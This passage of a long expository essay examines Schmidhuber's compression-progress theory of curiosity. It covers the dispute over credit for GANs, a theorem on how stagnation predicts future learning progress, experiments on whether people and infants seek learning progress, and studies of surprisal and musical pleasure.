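By contrast, David Ha has acknowledged Schmidhuber's influence on *World Models*, a paper they wrote together in 2018. In a talk reported by Sakana AI (2026), the Tokyo company he co-founded, Ha said that he had gone back through Schmidhuber's papers from 1990 onwards and had learned from them to divide an agent into a controller and a world model. No comparable statement connects GANs with adversarial curiosity.

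Another contributor to the Stack Exchange page calls the GAN paper plagiarism, arguing that it shares a principle with predictability minimization and does not cite it. But the published paper does cite predictability minimization, and the shared principle is weak evidence of copying because at least one outsider had independently arrived at much the same design. Based on what is publicly known, independent invention is more likely than plagiarism.

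### Who should get the credit?

A later inventor can owe an earlier one a citation even without having read the earlier work, so independent invention does not settle priority. Analytics India Magazine quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, as objecting that Schmidhuber wants whoever had "the germ of an idea" to get credit for everything that follows. Schmidhuber replies that Einstein did not build GPS, which relies on relativity, and that dated publications decide such disputes, however many people disagree.

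The example supports both of them. Einstein is credited with relativity but not with inventing satellite navigation. By the same standard, Schmidhuber has priority over Goodfellow for training neural networks against each other, with one minimizing the quantity that the other maximizes. Facebook's *A path to unsupervised learning through adversarial networks* (2016) stated that Goodfellow and his colleagues originally proposed adversarial training, which is wrong if the phrase covers all such contests. They can claim the GAN itself, with its labels marking data as real or generated, the proof about distributions and a working system. MIT Technology Review's statement that Goodfellow invented the GAN is therefore better supported.

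Making the idea work is a large part of the claim to have invented GANs, though the first results were modest. On an estimate of how well it fitted unseen examples, the generator scored 225 for handwritten digits, above the 214 of the best rival in the comparison, but 2,057 for faces, below the best rival's 2,110. Goodfellow says that interest took off only in 2015, when other researchers produced better images with LAPGAN and DCGAN, so credit for what came afterwards must be shared more widely still.

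Institutions have not agreed on who deserves credit. NeurIPS gave the GAN paper its Test of Time award in 2024. Sakana AI appointed Schmidhuber its chief scientific advisor in September 2026, and its report of a symposium that October lists artificial curiosity through generative and adversarial networks among the ideas he pioneered. Sakana is not a neutral judge of its own advisor, though it does not claim in the report that he invented GANs. The dispute now matters less for image generation itself. According to Goodfellow, methods that avoid training one network inside the training of another have overtaken GANs, and adversarial training survives as a component of some newer systems.

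## Whether future compression progress can be predicted

An agent has to choose what to study before it knows how much there is to learn, whether its reward comes from an opponent's mistakes or from saved bits. A robot with two unread books cannot choose between them by studying both and counting the bits each one saved, because by then it has spent the effort on both.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber treat the problem of predicting future compression progress as one of the obstacles to machines that keep improving by themselves. They call data interesting if more work on it is likely to bring more compression progress. This definition requires a forecast, while Schmidhuber's older one used progress measured as it happened.

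An agent could try to learn the forecast from experience, as Schmidhuber's controller does when it learns which actions lead to reward. Herrmann and Schmidhuber give three reasons why this is hard:

- **The target moves.** A book that would teach the agent a lot today will teach it nothing once it has read it.
- **Each example costs a lot.** To find out how much a dataset would teach, the agent may have to run a whole training phase, and that gives the predictor a single example to learn from.
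- **Credit is unclear.** Training mixes many examples together, so it is difficult to tell which of them reduced the error.

MAGELLAN's predictor eases the second problem by sharing evidence between goals with similar wording, but it still needs progress on some related goal first. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask the more basic question of whether past progress on some data carries any information about future progress.

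### Description length against running time

Let x be a string that joins the agent's compressed history and a new object, so that the prediction depends on what the agent already knows. Let Kʳ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within r steps. With very little time, the program has to contain x in full, so the curve of Kʳ(x) against r starts at the length of x. More time allows slower but shorter programs, and the curve falls in steps until it reaches the Kolmogorov complexity of x. For a million digits of π, the curve falls steeply once there is time to calculate them. A drop marks a discovery that becomes possible with that much computation.

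Herrmann and Schmidhuber use a second curve to work out how likely another drop is. The curve comes from algorithmic statistics, the study of how to separate structure from noise in a single string. It is based on describing x with a model and an index. The model is a finite set of strings that includes x, and the index identifies x within that set.

A string of 400 random bits followed by 600 zeros can be described by a model, which is a set of strings containing it, and an index that identifies it within that set. The set of all 1,000-bit strings needs almost no description, but the index then takes 1,000 bits. The set of 1,000-bit strings ending in 600 zeros also has a short description, and its index takes only 400 bits, so the total drops by nearly 600 bits. If the model also specifies the first random bit, it grows by one bit and the index shrinks by one, which saves nothing. A drop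 in the total therefore means that the model has captured a regularity rather than just memorised bits.

The two curves have matching drops, up to logarithmic terms, if one measures running time with the busy beaver function. BB(i) is the largest number of steps that any i-bit program can run before halting. A drop at a model complexity of i bits corresponds to a drop at a running time of BB(i). *Algorithmic statistics revisited* (2015) explains that this time scale is so coarse that the choice of computer makes no difference.

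The stagnation length is t − m, where m is the model complexity at the last drop and t is the highest complexity at which the agent has seen the curve. If the last drop came at 50 bits and the agent has seen the curve up to 60 bits, the stagnation length is 10 bits.

### Why the odds halve with every bit

Herrmann and Schmidhuber count strings in their proof, using results from Vereshchagin and Shen's *Algorithmic statistics* (2016). If a string's final description is k bits long and its curve last drops at m, the remaining k − m bits are noise. They can take any values, so about 2^(k−m) strings share the same curve.

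In the example above, suppose the description is now 160 bits long. If no further drop comes, 110 bits are noise and about 2¹¹⁰ strings fit. If the last drop comes at 60, about 2¹⁰⁰ strings fit, and including strings with still later drops roughly doubles this number. Another drop is rare because it would turn some of the apparent noise into structure, and far fewer strings have that much structure.

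How likely each string is depends on the prior, the probabilities assumed before seeing any data. The Length Prior is the chance that a monkey typing random bits produces the string. All the strings that fit the observed curve have the same length n, so they are equally likely and the count settles the matter:

P(another drop) = 2^(−(t−m) + O(log n)).

The main term for 10 bits of stagnation is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Ignoring the logarithmic terms, half of that chance falls within the next bit of model complexity and 97% within the next five.

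Under the Algorithmic Prior, the monkey types a program, and the string is whatever the program prints. This makes strings with short descriptions more likely, which favours curves that can still drop a long way. The formula above still holds, but the expected progress is larger and depends on the gap, k − t, between the current description length and the complexity observed so far. The table compares the two priors for a gap of 100 bits after a long stagnation.

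| | Length Prior | Algorithmic Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Relative chance of another drop | 1 | 99 |
| Expected saving if a drop comes | 2 bits | 50 bits |
| Relative expected progress | 1 | 2,475 |

Both priors can obey the same formula and still differ 99-fold because the O(log n) term can include factors of this size. With 10 bits of stagnation and a gap of 100, the leading terms of the proof give a chance of about 1 in 500 under the Length Prior and 1 in 6 under the Algorithmic Prior. For a million-bit string, log₂ n is about 20, so one such term could outweigh the 10 bits. The theorem constrains only stagnation that is much longer than log n, so the figure of 1 in 1,000 illustrates the trend but is not a usable probability.

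The Speed Prior, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, also penalises running time, giving half the weight to a program that takes twice as long. A later drop needs a running time of BB(t) instead of BB(m), and the busy beaver function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. For two-symbol Turing machines, the longest run that halts takes 107 steps with four internal states and 47,176,870 with five. The penalty makes the chance of another drop practically zero, so the expected progress is zero too. Herrmann and Schmidhuber say that this is partly an artefact of such extreme running times, and that realistic ones would lower the expectation less.

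### Running every short program

No one can observe running times on the busy beaver scale, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also tested three simple systems that can, in principle, perform any computation. In each system, they ran every program up to a certain length for at most 100,000 steps.

| System | Programs | Number run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-tag systems, which repeatedly delete two symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end | Rules with a combined length of up to 13, starting from "aaa" | About 120 million |
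| Rule 110, which updates a row of cells according to their neighbours | Starting patterns of up to 25 bits on a ring of 512 cells | About 34 million |
| Brainfuck, a minimal programming language | Up to 11 of its instructions, leaving out the one for input | About 2.3 billion |

When several programs with different running times printed the same output, the researchers could plot the output's actual description length against time. They then averaged the remaining progress across outputs, weighting the outputs by each prior. In all three systems, this average shrank towards zero as the time since the last progress grew, and it was highest under the Algorithmic Prior. The Speed Prior did not rule out progress, although it does in the theory. With Rule 110, it gave results close to the Algorithmic Prior's because no Rule 110 program finishes very quickly.

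The experiments support the direction of the theorem but not its rate, because they count ordinary steps while the theorem predicts a halving per bit on the busy beaver scale. The experiments' limits also lower the average, because a program of 11 instructions leaves little to save after one or two drops, and a cutoff at 100,000 steps excludes any later discovery.

### From ideal curves to training runs

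Herrmann and Schmidhuber apply the same idea to neural networks, with training steps in place of running time. A freshly initialised network has a short description, since a random seed and the code that uses it specify all the weights. As training goes on, the weights take more bits to describe and the data take fewer. These changes cancel if the network only memorises, but the total number of bits drops if it finds a regularity that covers many examples.

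When a model reasons step by step before answering (chain-of-thought), the number of reasoning steps is the running time, and the description length is the number of bits needed to specify the correct answer given that reasoning. If ten more steps raise the probability of the correct answer from 1/1,024 to 1/2, the description length falls from 10 bits to 1.

The theorem, however, is about the shortest description available at each running time, which no learner knows. The descriptions found in a single training run may remain much longer than that. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider it reasonable to assume that a well-calibrated system stays close to the shortest length, but they do not test this.

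Some trained models learn in a way that should be rare if the theorem applied to them. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on puzzles in a programming language it had never seen. Before training, it solved none of them in 128 attempts each. After a warm-up that rewarded partial solutions, they rewarded only complete ones. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%. An agent that gave up on stalled tasks would have abandoned this one before the climb. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning on tasks of mixed difficulty can produce a series of such plateaus, each followed by rapid mastery.

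*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that a network gets trapped in a poor solution until random variation between training batches frees it. The logarithm of the time to escape is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. If the chance of escape is the same at every step, the length of the stagnation doesn't help predict when it will end. A network that has been trapped for 1,000 steps is as likely to escape in the next hundred as one that has been trapped for ten.

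These cases are consistent with the theorem, which allows late drops but makes them rare. Vereshchagin and Shen construct strings for which no model achieves any compression until it specifies the whole string. Researchers tend to write about plateaus that ended, so the published cases do not show how often a stalled run recovers.

A plateau also depends on what one measures. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) describes a one-layer transformer trained to add neighbouring numbers in a list. Between training steps 50 and 150, its error barely fell, but its attention, the part of the network that selects which inputs to use, shifted steadily towards the right numbers. Gradient-momentum coupling might have detected this progress.

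### Recency, size and content

In the theorem, how recently the last drop occurred matters far more than the size or number of past drops. Most curricula based on learning progress instead favour the tasks with the largest recent gain, according to *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026). Suppose one task saved 5,000 bits and then stalled, while another has just saved 50. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's rule picks the second task, whereas a rule based on size picks the first until the 5,000-bit gain falls outside the period it measures.

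That period is usually short, so the two rules mostly disagree about pairs of tasks that have both improved recently. The theorem is too imprecise to resolve those cases, because its logarithmic terms can be larger than a difference of a few bits in stagnation. Under the Algorithmic Prior, expected progress depends on the size of the gap as well as on recency. Increasing the gap from 100 bits to 1,000 raises expected progress about a hundredfold, enough to offset nearly seven bits of stagnation. A long recording of static also has a large gap, so some of this extra progress is expected from noise.

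Neither rule helps with a task on which the agent has made no progress yet. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that methods based on past gains cannot distinguish between such tasks, and that they also ignore how practice on one task helps with others. In a game, collecting wood may be worth learning mainly because it is needed to make tools. Before training, they used a language model to predict, from descriptions of the tasks and the learner, which tasks would help with which others and where practice was likely to lead to progress. They tested this on 256 goals in Craftax, a survival game. When the aim was to master one particular goal, the agent made substantial progress on goals where a method using learning progress alone had achieved little or nothing. Across all 256 goals, the gains were modest for an agent limited to basic actions and larger for one that could reuse whole skills.

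This is evidence that content predicts progress, at least progress in skill. Gangloff similarly found that content helps predict which theorems mathematicians single out. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that using content amounts to choosing a better prior. A mathematical proof might call for a prior with many drops, and a noisy recording for one that levels off early. This is formally correct, but most of the prediction then comes from the chosen prior, and the theorem covers only the three general priors.

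They themselves doubt that those three priors describe the natural world. In biology or the weather, each discovery seems to open up further puzzles, so a long record of progress should predict future progress better than the date of the last success does. Nobody has yet defined a prior with this property. In an earlier position paper, *Interestingness is an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) warn that machine-generated data may lack such depth. An agent could then make quick progress on its own exercises, take this as a sign of more to come, and find nothing further.

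A decisive test on trained models would start with perhaps a thousand datasets and tasks, including some pure noise, chosen before anyone knew which were learnable. Researchers would track the total description length of model and data in every run. At several points they would record the time since that length last dropped, the size of the drop, the remaining description length, a language model's assessment of the content, and a measure of movement in the weights. They would continue every run for a hundred times as long, even those that looked hopeless, and check which measure best predicted the bits saved later. In a second round, they would use each measure to divide the same computing budget among new tasks. If Herrmann and Schmidhuber are right, the time since the last drop should predict better than the size of that drop, and the chance of another drop should keep falling as the wait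 grows. If that chance stays level, a stall would not by itself be a reason to give up on a task.

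## Whether people explore where they learn fastest

In 2009, Schmidhuber proposed testing his theory by having people predict sequences with hidden patterns and rate their enjoyment. If the theory is right, enjoyment should peak while they improve fastest and vanish when they stop improving. Psychologists have mostly studied whether people who are free to choose what to work on pick the activity at which they are currently getting better, because choices are easier to record than pleasure.

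Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer proposed in 2007 that people explore where they learn fastest. According to their learning progress hypothesis, the brain tracks how fast performance is changing on each activity and makes a person more curious about the activities where it changes most. This is a weaker claim than Schmidhuber's, because progress can be a rising share of correct answers and the brain doesn't have to measure progress in bits.

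### Seven routes to an inverted U

Curiosity often peaks in the middle. People who read general-knowledge questions are most curious about an answer when they are moderately confident that they know it, and less curious when they are sure or have no idea. On a graph of curiosity against knowledge, this looks like an upside-down U. Learning progress would explain the curve if beginners improve slowly and experts have no room left to improve. However, Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious U*, describe seven theories that can produce it, and four of them involve no measure of improvement:

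- Berlyne's conflict theory multiplies the uncertainty between possible answers by their average strength. Someone who wonders whether the hottest planet is Venus or Mercury has two strong candidates. A novice has only weak ones, and an expert has just one.
- The information-gap theory, which George Loewenstein introduced in 1994, multiplies uncertainty by the attention a question receives. Learning about a topic draws attention to it but also removes uncertainty, so the product is largest partway through.
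- Janet Metcalfe's theory of proximal learning ties curiosity to the feeling of being close to an answer. It is strongest when the answer is on the tip of the tongue, and drops to zero when the person remembers it.
- John Atkinson's theory of achievement motivation makes the appeal of a task proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the expected chance of success. This is 0.25 for an even chance and only 0.09 for a 90% chance.

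Usefulness can produce the curve too. Rachit Dubey and Thomas Griffiths define the value of a person's knowledge as

V = Σ pᵢcᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of meeting thing i again and cᵢ is the person's confidence in dealing with it. Suppose that confidence rises quickly at first and then levels off, and that things people have met often are likely to come up again. The value of one more look is then proportional to −(1 − c) ln(1 − c), which is largest at a confidence of about 63%. If everything is equally likely to come up again, the peak disappears, and people should study whatever they know least about.

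The learning progress hypothesis's predictions also depend on when people learn fastest. If they learn fastest at the very beginning, it predicts a preference for the unfamiliar and no inverted U. The presence or absence of an inverted U therefore doesn't show whether people follow progress. A task that stays moderately difficult is a better test. If someone keeps guessing coin tosses and is right half the time, Atkinson's formula predicts lasting interest, while the learning progress hypothesis predicts none.

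### Where infants and students look

Some evidence comes from eye movements. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi calculated Bayesian surprise, or information gain, at each point in video clips and found that viewers tended to shift their gaze towards points where surprise was high. But a glance takes a fraction of a second, so this result is more about what attracts attention than about what people choose to learn.

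Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, measured when infants aged seven and eight months stopped watching a sequence of events. In the first experiment, 42 infants saw a screen rise and fall in front of a box that sometimes held a toy. The toy's probability of appearing varied between sequences, and each sequence ended when the infant looked away for a second. A simple Bayesian model gave the surprisal of each event. For example, after the toy has appeared four times in a row, the model gives it a 5/6 chance of appearing again, so its presence has a surprisal of 0.26 bits and its absence 2.58 bits.

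Infants were least likely to look away when an event carried about 1.25 bits of surprise, and more likely to look away when events were very predictable or very surprising. The effect was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). It was larger in a second experiment, in which 30 infants watched three boxes.

These results show a preference for a moderate level of surprisal, which is not the same as a preference for progress. If a box holds its toy half the time, each reveal has a surprisal of about 1 bit, close to the preferred value, for as long as the infant watches. An infant who sought that level of surprisal would keep watching, while one who sought progress would lose interest after learning that the box was unpredictable. The analysis did not separate these two possibilities.

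A task that Francesco Poli and others introduced in 2020 comes closer to doing so. A shape appeared in the middle of a screen and then in one of four corners, with one corner more likely than the rest. The researchers calculated how much each appearance should change an observer's beliefs about where the shape would appear, a quantity called information gain. If an appearance raises the estimated probability of one corner from 25% to 40% and lowers the others to 20% each, the information gain is 0.078 bits.

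In *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (2025), De Boer, Poli and colleagues analysed data from 60 infants who did this task at eight months. The infants looked longer at events with more information gain, while surprisal had no significant effect. This is good evidence against the idea that infants just watch whatever surprises them, but it supports a preference for information gain more directly than one for improvement in performance. The link between curiosity and later intelligence is less secure. The researchers did not find the linear relationship they had planned to test, and the curved one they found instead came mainly from the most curious third of the infants.

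What adults find moderately complex changes with experience. Forest, Siegelman and Finn (2022), in *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience*, showed students four streams of shapes at once, ranging from fully predictable pairs to a random order. At intervals, a four-leaf clover appeared among three-leaf ones in the same four places. Students found it faster where they were already paying attention, so their speed showed which stream they had been following. Over time, their attention shifted to more complex streams, and better learners shifted earlier. A person following learning progress would behave like this, but so would someone who always wanted the same amount of surprise relative to what they already knew.

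### Four families of monsters

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct test of the hypothesis. It analysed the choices of 382 people who played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned the answer. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in only one visible feature, which determined the food they liked. For example, a monster with a big flame might like fries and one with a small flame might like salad. Two other families had harder rules. In the fourth, the computer chose the food at random each time, so there was nothing to learn.

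Everyone first played each family 15 times and then made 250 free choices. The researchers told 196 players to learn as much as they could about all four families, because a test would follow. They gave the other 186 no goal.

| Family | Share of choices, no goal | Share of choices, test expected |
|---|---|---|
| One feature varies and decides the food | 33.0% | 20.6% |
| Two features vary and one decides | 21.4% | 19.3% |
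| Two features vary and decide together | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Food is random | 23.4% | 36.9% |

The last figure fits the hypothesis poorly, because people who were trying to learn made 36.92% of their choices, about 92 out of 250, from the one family where there was nothing to learn. Players who had mastered the other three families had no progress left to make, so their choices are little evidence either way. But among the people trying to learn, even those who had mastered only one or two families favoured the hard ones.

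A better explanation lies in the instructions. Players expected questions on all four families and weren't told that one was random, so practising the one they did worst at was a sensible way to prepare. This fits an account in which people practise what they think will be useful, though here they mistakenly believed the random family could be learned. Players given a goal still learned more overall. Of these, 88 of 196 mastered all three learnable families, getting at least 13 of 15 guesses right, compared with 52 of 186 players without a goal.

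#### Does progress help predict the choices?

To find out whether progress mattered as well as difficulty, Ten and colleagues fitted a model to each player's choices. It gives each family an appeal of

U = w_PC · PC + w_LP · LP.

PC is the share of correct guesses in the player's last 15 turns with that family. LP, the measure of progress, is the absolute difference between the share correct in the first ten of those turns and the share correct in the last nine. A player who got five of the first ten right and eight of the last nine has an LP of 0.39. The weights w_PC and w_LP measure how much each quantity affected the player's choices.

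The researchers compared this model with random choice and with versions that used only one of the two quantities, using a score that penalises extra parameters. The combined model scored best for 71% of the players who expected a test and 74% of those who did not. Recent changes in performance therefore help predict what people do next, even after accounting for their level of performance, whether or not anyone has asked them to learn.

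This doesn't mean that most people seek progress. The average weight on progress, on a scale from −1 to 1, was only 0.08 without a goal and 0.06 with one. The weights varied so widely that many players must have had negative ones, meaning they tended to avoid families where their performance was changing.

The measure also picks up noise. A player who guesses at random gets more right in one stretch than the other by luck, and because the formula ignores the sign of the difference, these differences don't cancel out. They average about 14 percentage points, compared with zero for a family the player has mastered. An agent that maximised this quantity could therefore keep returning to the random family. In the game, players with a high weight on progress favoured the hardest learnable family instead, so noise probably doesn't explain the whole result.

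Players whose choices depended mainly on progress also learned more than players who mainly looked for low scores. In the first group, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% in the second. This matches what the theory predicts about avoiding unlearnable tasks. However, the researchers grouped players by their choices rather than assigning them strategies, so other differences between the players could have contributed.

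### Leaving one game for another

In an earlier experiment, from 2014, Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb let adults choose among 64 games of varying difficulty and asked them how much they were improving. Their answers did not predict which game they chose next. People moved from easier games to harder ones and preferred new games to familiar ones. But people may judge their own progress badly, which is a reason to calculate it from their performance instead.

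*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) used a hide-and-seek game. Three characters hid behind a long hedge, and players clicked where they thought each would reappear. One character's hiding places varied a lot around a fairly stable spot, another stayed close to a spot that often moved, and the third was in between. The 55 adults in the analysis received no reward for good guesses and could switch characters at any time.

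Progress on each turn was the previous error minus the current one. The more progress people had just made, the less likely they were to switch characters, with an increase of one standard deviation cutting the rate of switching by about 12%. When they did switch, they usually had two characters to choose from. A one-standard-deviation advantage in novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.39, while the same advantage in expected progress multiplied them by 1.27. The influence of novelty faded as the game went on.

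This result comes closer than the monster game to showing that people seek improvement, because here a worse guess counted against a character. The change between two guesses is still a rough measure of learning, since a lucky guess after a bad one looks like improvement. The model also had no separate term for information gain, which tends to be high in the same situations as improvement.

Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, repeated the game on a touchscreen. They recruited 102 four-year-olds and analysed 87, who played about 28 turns on average. This time the analysis also tested a rival explanation, that children are simply drawn to the character they expect to be wrong about. Novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 1.34, expected progress multiplied them by 1.42, and expected error had no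 significant effect.

The result for progress was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the children as a group did not get significantly better at the game. The results on when they chose to leave were also mixed. Children who improved tended to stay while they were making progress. The estimated effect was reversed among weaker learners, which would mean that they left when they were improving, but the paper's text is inconsistent about the direction. A drive for progress is therefore plausible in young children but much less certain than in adults.

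### Trivia questions and the names of toys

If curiosity depends on how fast a person expects to learn, slower access to an answer should reduce it. Liquin (2026), in *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, tested this in three experiments with 419 people. In the first, 82 students rated their curiosity about trivia questions, knowing they would have to press a key either 15 or 60 times to see each answer. The shorter task took 3.4 seconds and the longer one took 11.5. Average curiosity was 3.53 out of 7 for the shorter task and 3.56 for the longer one.

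In the second experiment, participants who could skip the task chose to see fewer answers when the effort was high (4.1 out of ten, on average) than when it was low (4.9), but their curiosity ratings hardly differed. In the third experiment, participants had to solve a word puzzle within nine seconds to get the answer. They solved 95% of the easy puzzles they tried but only 42% of the hard ones. Among those who had to attempt every puzzle, curiosity ratings averaged 4.18 before easy puzzles and 4.17 before hard ones.

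The first two experiments are compatible with Schmidhuber's theory, because his reward counts the bits a discovery saves and not the time it takes. Only the controller, which has a limited life, needs to weigh the bits against the time. People's ratings may similarly reflect how much they would learn, and their choices how much they would learn per minute. The third experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that curiosity is a forecast of progress, since a smaller chance of getting the answer should lower the forecast. Liquin suggests that people imagine what they would learn if they succeeded and leave out the obstacles. However, the effort in these experiments was unrelated to the subject of the question. A difficult textbook might still reduce curiosity, because its difficulty is a sign that learning will be slow.

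Curiosity about trivia is hard to explain by compression progress. An isolated fact rarely makes anything else a person knows easier to store, so learning it is like memorising a page of random digits. An information gap explains this curiosity easily, because the answer removes uncertainty even if it has no further use. People may be curious about trivia because facts have often turned out to be connected to other things they know, but the experiments did not test this.

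Choosing what to learn does not always improve learning. Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence for Curiosity-Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants' Novel Word Learning*, showed four unfamiliar objects to 75 infants aged 20 to 23 months. A third of the infants could hear an object's made-up name by looking at the object for 0.7 seconds. Another third heard names in an order that an infant in the first group had chosen, and the rest heard them in a random order.

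When the infants later heard a name, their gaze shifted towards the right object by 8.5, 9.8 and 8.0 percentage points respectively. The data were about eight times as likely if the conditions made no difference as if they did, just short of the researchers' threshold of ten. With only 25 infants in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit.

This result is a reason not to assume that curiosity makes learning more efficient, but it provides little evidence about whether infants follow progress. The names were arbitrary and about equally hard to learn, so an infant seeking progress had no good reason to prefer one object to another. In the monster game, by contrast, choosing well meant avoiding a family that could not be learned.

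### Are people saving bits?

The monster and hide-and-seek games give fairly strong evidence that adults track their own progress and use it, along with novelty and difficulty, to decide what to do next. They don't show that people track compression, because the researchers measured percentages of correct guesses, distances on a screen or changes in belief, and in these games those measures and compression tend to change together. Someone who works out what a family of monsters eats answers more questions correctly, becomes more certain of the rule, and could also store the earlier turns in fewer bits. The experiments also didn't track enjoyment while people improved, so they don't test Schmidhuber's prediction about pleasure.

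An experiment can separate the explanations only in situations where the measures differ. Suppose a participant sees several machines, each of which has already printed a strip of 200 black and white squares. The strips stay in view, and the participant can ask for a hint about any machine.

- The first machine follows one of 16 rules, which are too hard to spot unaided, and the hint says which. The rule also produced the old strip.
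- The second printed its old strip at random and follows one of the same 16 rules only from the next square onwards. The hint again says which.
- The third is about to switch to a new coin that could have any of 16 biases, and the hint says that the coin is fair.
- The fourth prints black 75% of the time, as the participant already knows, and the hint adds nothing.

Naming one of 16 equally likely rules takes 4 bits, so the first hint replaces a 200-bit record with a 4-bit one.

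| Machine | Bits saved on the old strip | Information gain (bits) | Correct guesses before and after the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that explains the old strip | 196 | 4 | 50%, then 100% |
| Rule that starts now | 0 | 4 | 50%, then 100% |
| New coin that is fair | 0 | 4 | 50%, then 50% |
| Coin with a known bias | 0 | 0 | 75%, then 75% |

If people seek compression progress, they should prefer only the first machine. If they seek progress in guessing correctly, they should find the first two equally attractive, and if they seek information gain, the first three. If they prefer moderate difficulty, Atkinson's formula predicts that they will favour the third machine, where the chance of a correct guess is still 50% after the hint, followed by the fourth. Novelty gives them no reason to prefer any of the four, because they have seen the same amount of each, but a fifth machine without a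 strip could test for its effect. Usefulness gives them no reason to prefer either of the first two over the other, since both rules help equally from then on.

Each hint works only once, so participants would need many rounds with new machines of each kind, marked by colour, to learn which hints they liked. In each round they would choose a colour and rate their enjoyment after the hint. The experimenters would also ask beforehand what they believed about the rules, to check that the information gain was equal. If people consistently chose and enjoyed the first kind more than the second, the shorter record of the past would be the most likely reason. If they liked the two equally, a rising rate of success would explain their curiosity without the need to count bits.

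## Whether pleasure in music, images and reading follows compressibility

Music is a good place to test Schmidhuber's prediction about pleasure, because people listen for enjoyment and a computer can score every note. In his account, a song is beautiful to someone who can store it in few bits, and it is rewarding while that number of bits is falling. Most experiments have measured something close to the number of bits, not its decrease, and they have measured it for a typical listener rather than the person giving the ratings.

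### Scoring a melody in bits

In *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music* (2019), Gold, Pearce and colleagues used Information Dynamics of Music (IDyOM), a program that predicts each note from the notes before it. They trained it on 903 Western melodies, mostly German folk songs. The program combines what it learned from these melodies with patterns it finds in the current piece, and gives more weight to whichever source makes the more confident prediction.

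IDyOM calculates each note's surprisal and the uncertainty just before it, which is the average surprisal of the possible next notes, weighted by their probabilities. If it gives G a probability of 90% and A 10%, the uncertainty is 0.469 bits, as for the biased coin, but an A would have a high surprisal. If four notes are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits, and so is the surprisal of whichever note comes.

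A melody's average surprisal is the number of bits per note needed to store it, so it measures compressibility for a program trained on folk songs, not for the person listening. Gold and colleagues chose a version that gave long notes more weight, and it explained only 13% of the variation in how unexpected 24 other listeners found the melodies.

Average surprisal also doesn't show whether a listener is learning. Suppose a listener gradually works out one melody, so that its surprisal falls steadily from 5 bits a note to 1, while another melody stays at 3 bits throughout. Both average 3 bits, but only the first gives the listener any compression progress.

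### Do people like moderately surprising music?

In the first of two studies, Gold and colleagues had 43 people rate 55 unaccompanied melodies of about 30 seconds each, and discarded the ratings of any melody a listener recognised. The fitted curve for liking was an inverted U that peaked about 1.2 standard deviations below the set's average surprisal, so listeners preferred fairly predictable melodies. The curve explained 26.3% of the variation in ratings, only slightly more than the 25.3% explained by a straight line, and 12 of the 43 listeners did not show an inverted U.

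Gold and colleagues cite a review of 57 earlier studies, only 15 of which showed the full curve. According to *Surprise, Liking and Error Perception in Musical Listening*, another 35 showed a steady rise or fall, which fits one half of the curve. A theory is hard to contradict when a rise, a fall and a peak all count as support for it.

*Uncertainty and surprise jointly predict musical pleasure* (Cheung, Harrison and colleagues, 2019) scored chords instead of melodies, using a model that learned from about 80,000 chords in American pop songs. Thirty-nine adults then rated just over 1,000 chords, in 30 progressions without the songs' melodies or words (Cheung, Harrison and colleagues, 2023, *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure*). Chords gave the most pleasure when the model's prediction was confident but wrong, or when its prediction was uncertain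 and a likely chord followed.

Ratings of the melodies from 2019 only partly fit this pattern. Listeners preferred unsurprising melodies when uncertainty was high, but they liked the most surprising melodies least even when uncertainty was low. Gold, Pearce and colleagues (2023), in *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies*, had 24 people rate 50 of the melodies in a brain scanner and found Cheung and colleagues' full pattern.

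*Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences* (2025), a study with two large samples, again found an inverted U, but the effect of uncertainty was reversed. According to its abstract, reprinted in MindBlog's *Predictability and the pleasure of music* (2025), people preferred small surprises in melodies with low uncertainty and larger surprises in melodies with high uncertainty. Both this study and the 2019 one interpret their results as evidence that learning is rewarding. If opposite results can support the same idea, it is not yet precise enough to predict which music people will like.

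These comparisons related liking to the complexity of a chord at one moment or to the average complexity of a melody, so none of them measured compression progress.

A melody's complexity alone doesn't determine how much people like it, either. In *Context changes judgments of liking and predictability for melodies*, Albury, Bianco and colleagues (2023) played 24 melodies from the Western repertoire and 24 simpler ones, written for an experiment, to 235 listeners. Some listeners heard only one set, and others heard both sets mixed. Mixing them raised the average liking of the repertoire melodies from 4.35 to 4.99 out of 7 and lowered that of the simpler ones from 3.93 to 3.35.

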